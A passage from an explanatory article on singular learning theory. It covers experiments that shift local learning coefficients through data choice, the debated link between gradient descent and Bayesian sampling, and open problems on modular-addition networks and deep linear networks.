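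This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers chose the data to shift the LLCs and the new networks changed as predicted. But new examples can also affect training in other ways, and one of the two changes worked through a different mechanism from the planned one. The result also shows that a favoured solution need not be a desirable one, since making Nested more complex produced networks that fitted their training data but got nearly all of the missing sequences wrong.

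### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

All the theorems about λ concern Bayesian posteriors, but these networks learned by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on small batches of data. *Patterning* calls the assumption that gradient descent finds the solutions a posterior favours "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". Lau and colleagues also say it is unknown whether the connection between λ and generalisation holds outside the Bayesian setting.

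Skalse considers this gap unimportant, because gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in experiments. Murfet thinks the gap is probably larger than Skalse does. Another commenter argued that unless we clearly distinguish gradient descent from Bayesian sampling, we can't explain why networks learning modular addition sometimes memorise their training data.

Cullen and colleagues give the usual argument for a connection. If the steps and batches are small, the randomness of the batches acts like noise, and gradient descent approximately samples from a flattened posterior. The simplest version assumes equally strong noise in every direction, which can't be right at weights that fit every training example perfectly, because each example's gradient is zero there and the noise disappears. Gradient descent stops at such weights, while a posterior sampler keeps moving and eventually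 spends most of its time where there is more volume.

Levine's September 2026 survey poses two open problems on these questions. One uses the same kind of squaring network for modular addition. Researchers have found that trained networks solve this task with waves, as in a Fourier series, and Levine describes exact solutions in which each active hidden unit uses a single frequency. The problem is to prove or refute that every exact fit with the smallest local coefficient near such a solution also has this form. The first case to try is p = 5 with nine hidden units. A proof would connect a small λ to a mechanism that people can read from the weights, and a counterexample would show that a nearby exact fit can have the smallest λ without using that mechanism.

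The other problem concerns gradient descent and needs the version of the local coefficient for saddles that Levine is looking for. Levine asks for a proof or refutation of the claim that this quantity rises at each step as a deep linear network trains and its loss falls. Deep linear networks are a good place to start because their training can be solved exactly. As a first check, Levine suggests running the estimator of Lau and colleagues along a simulated training run.
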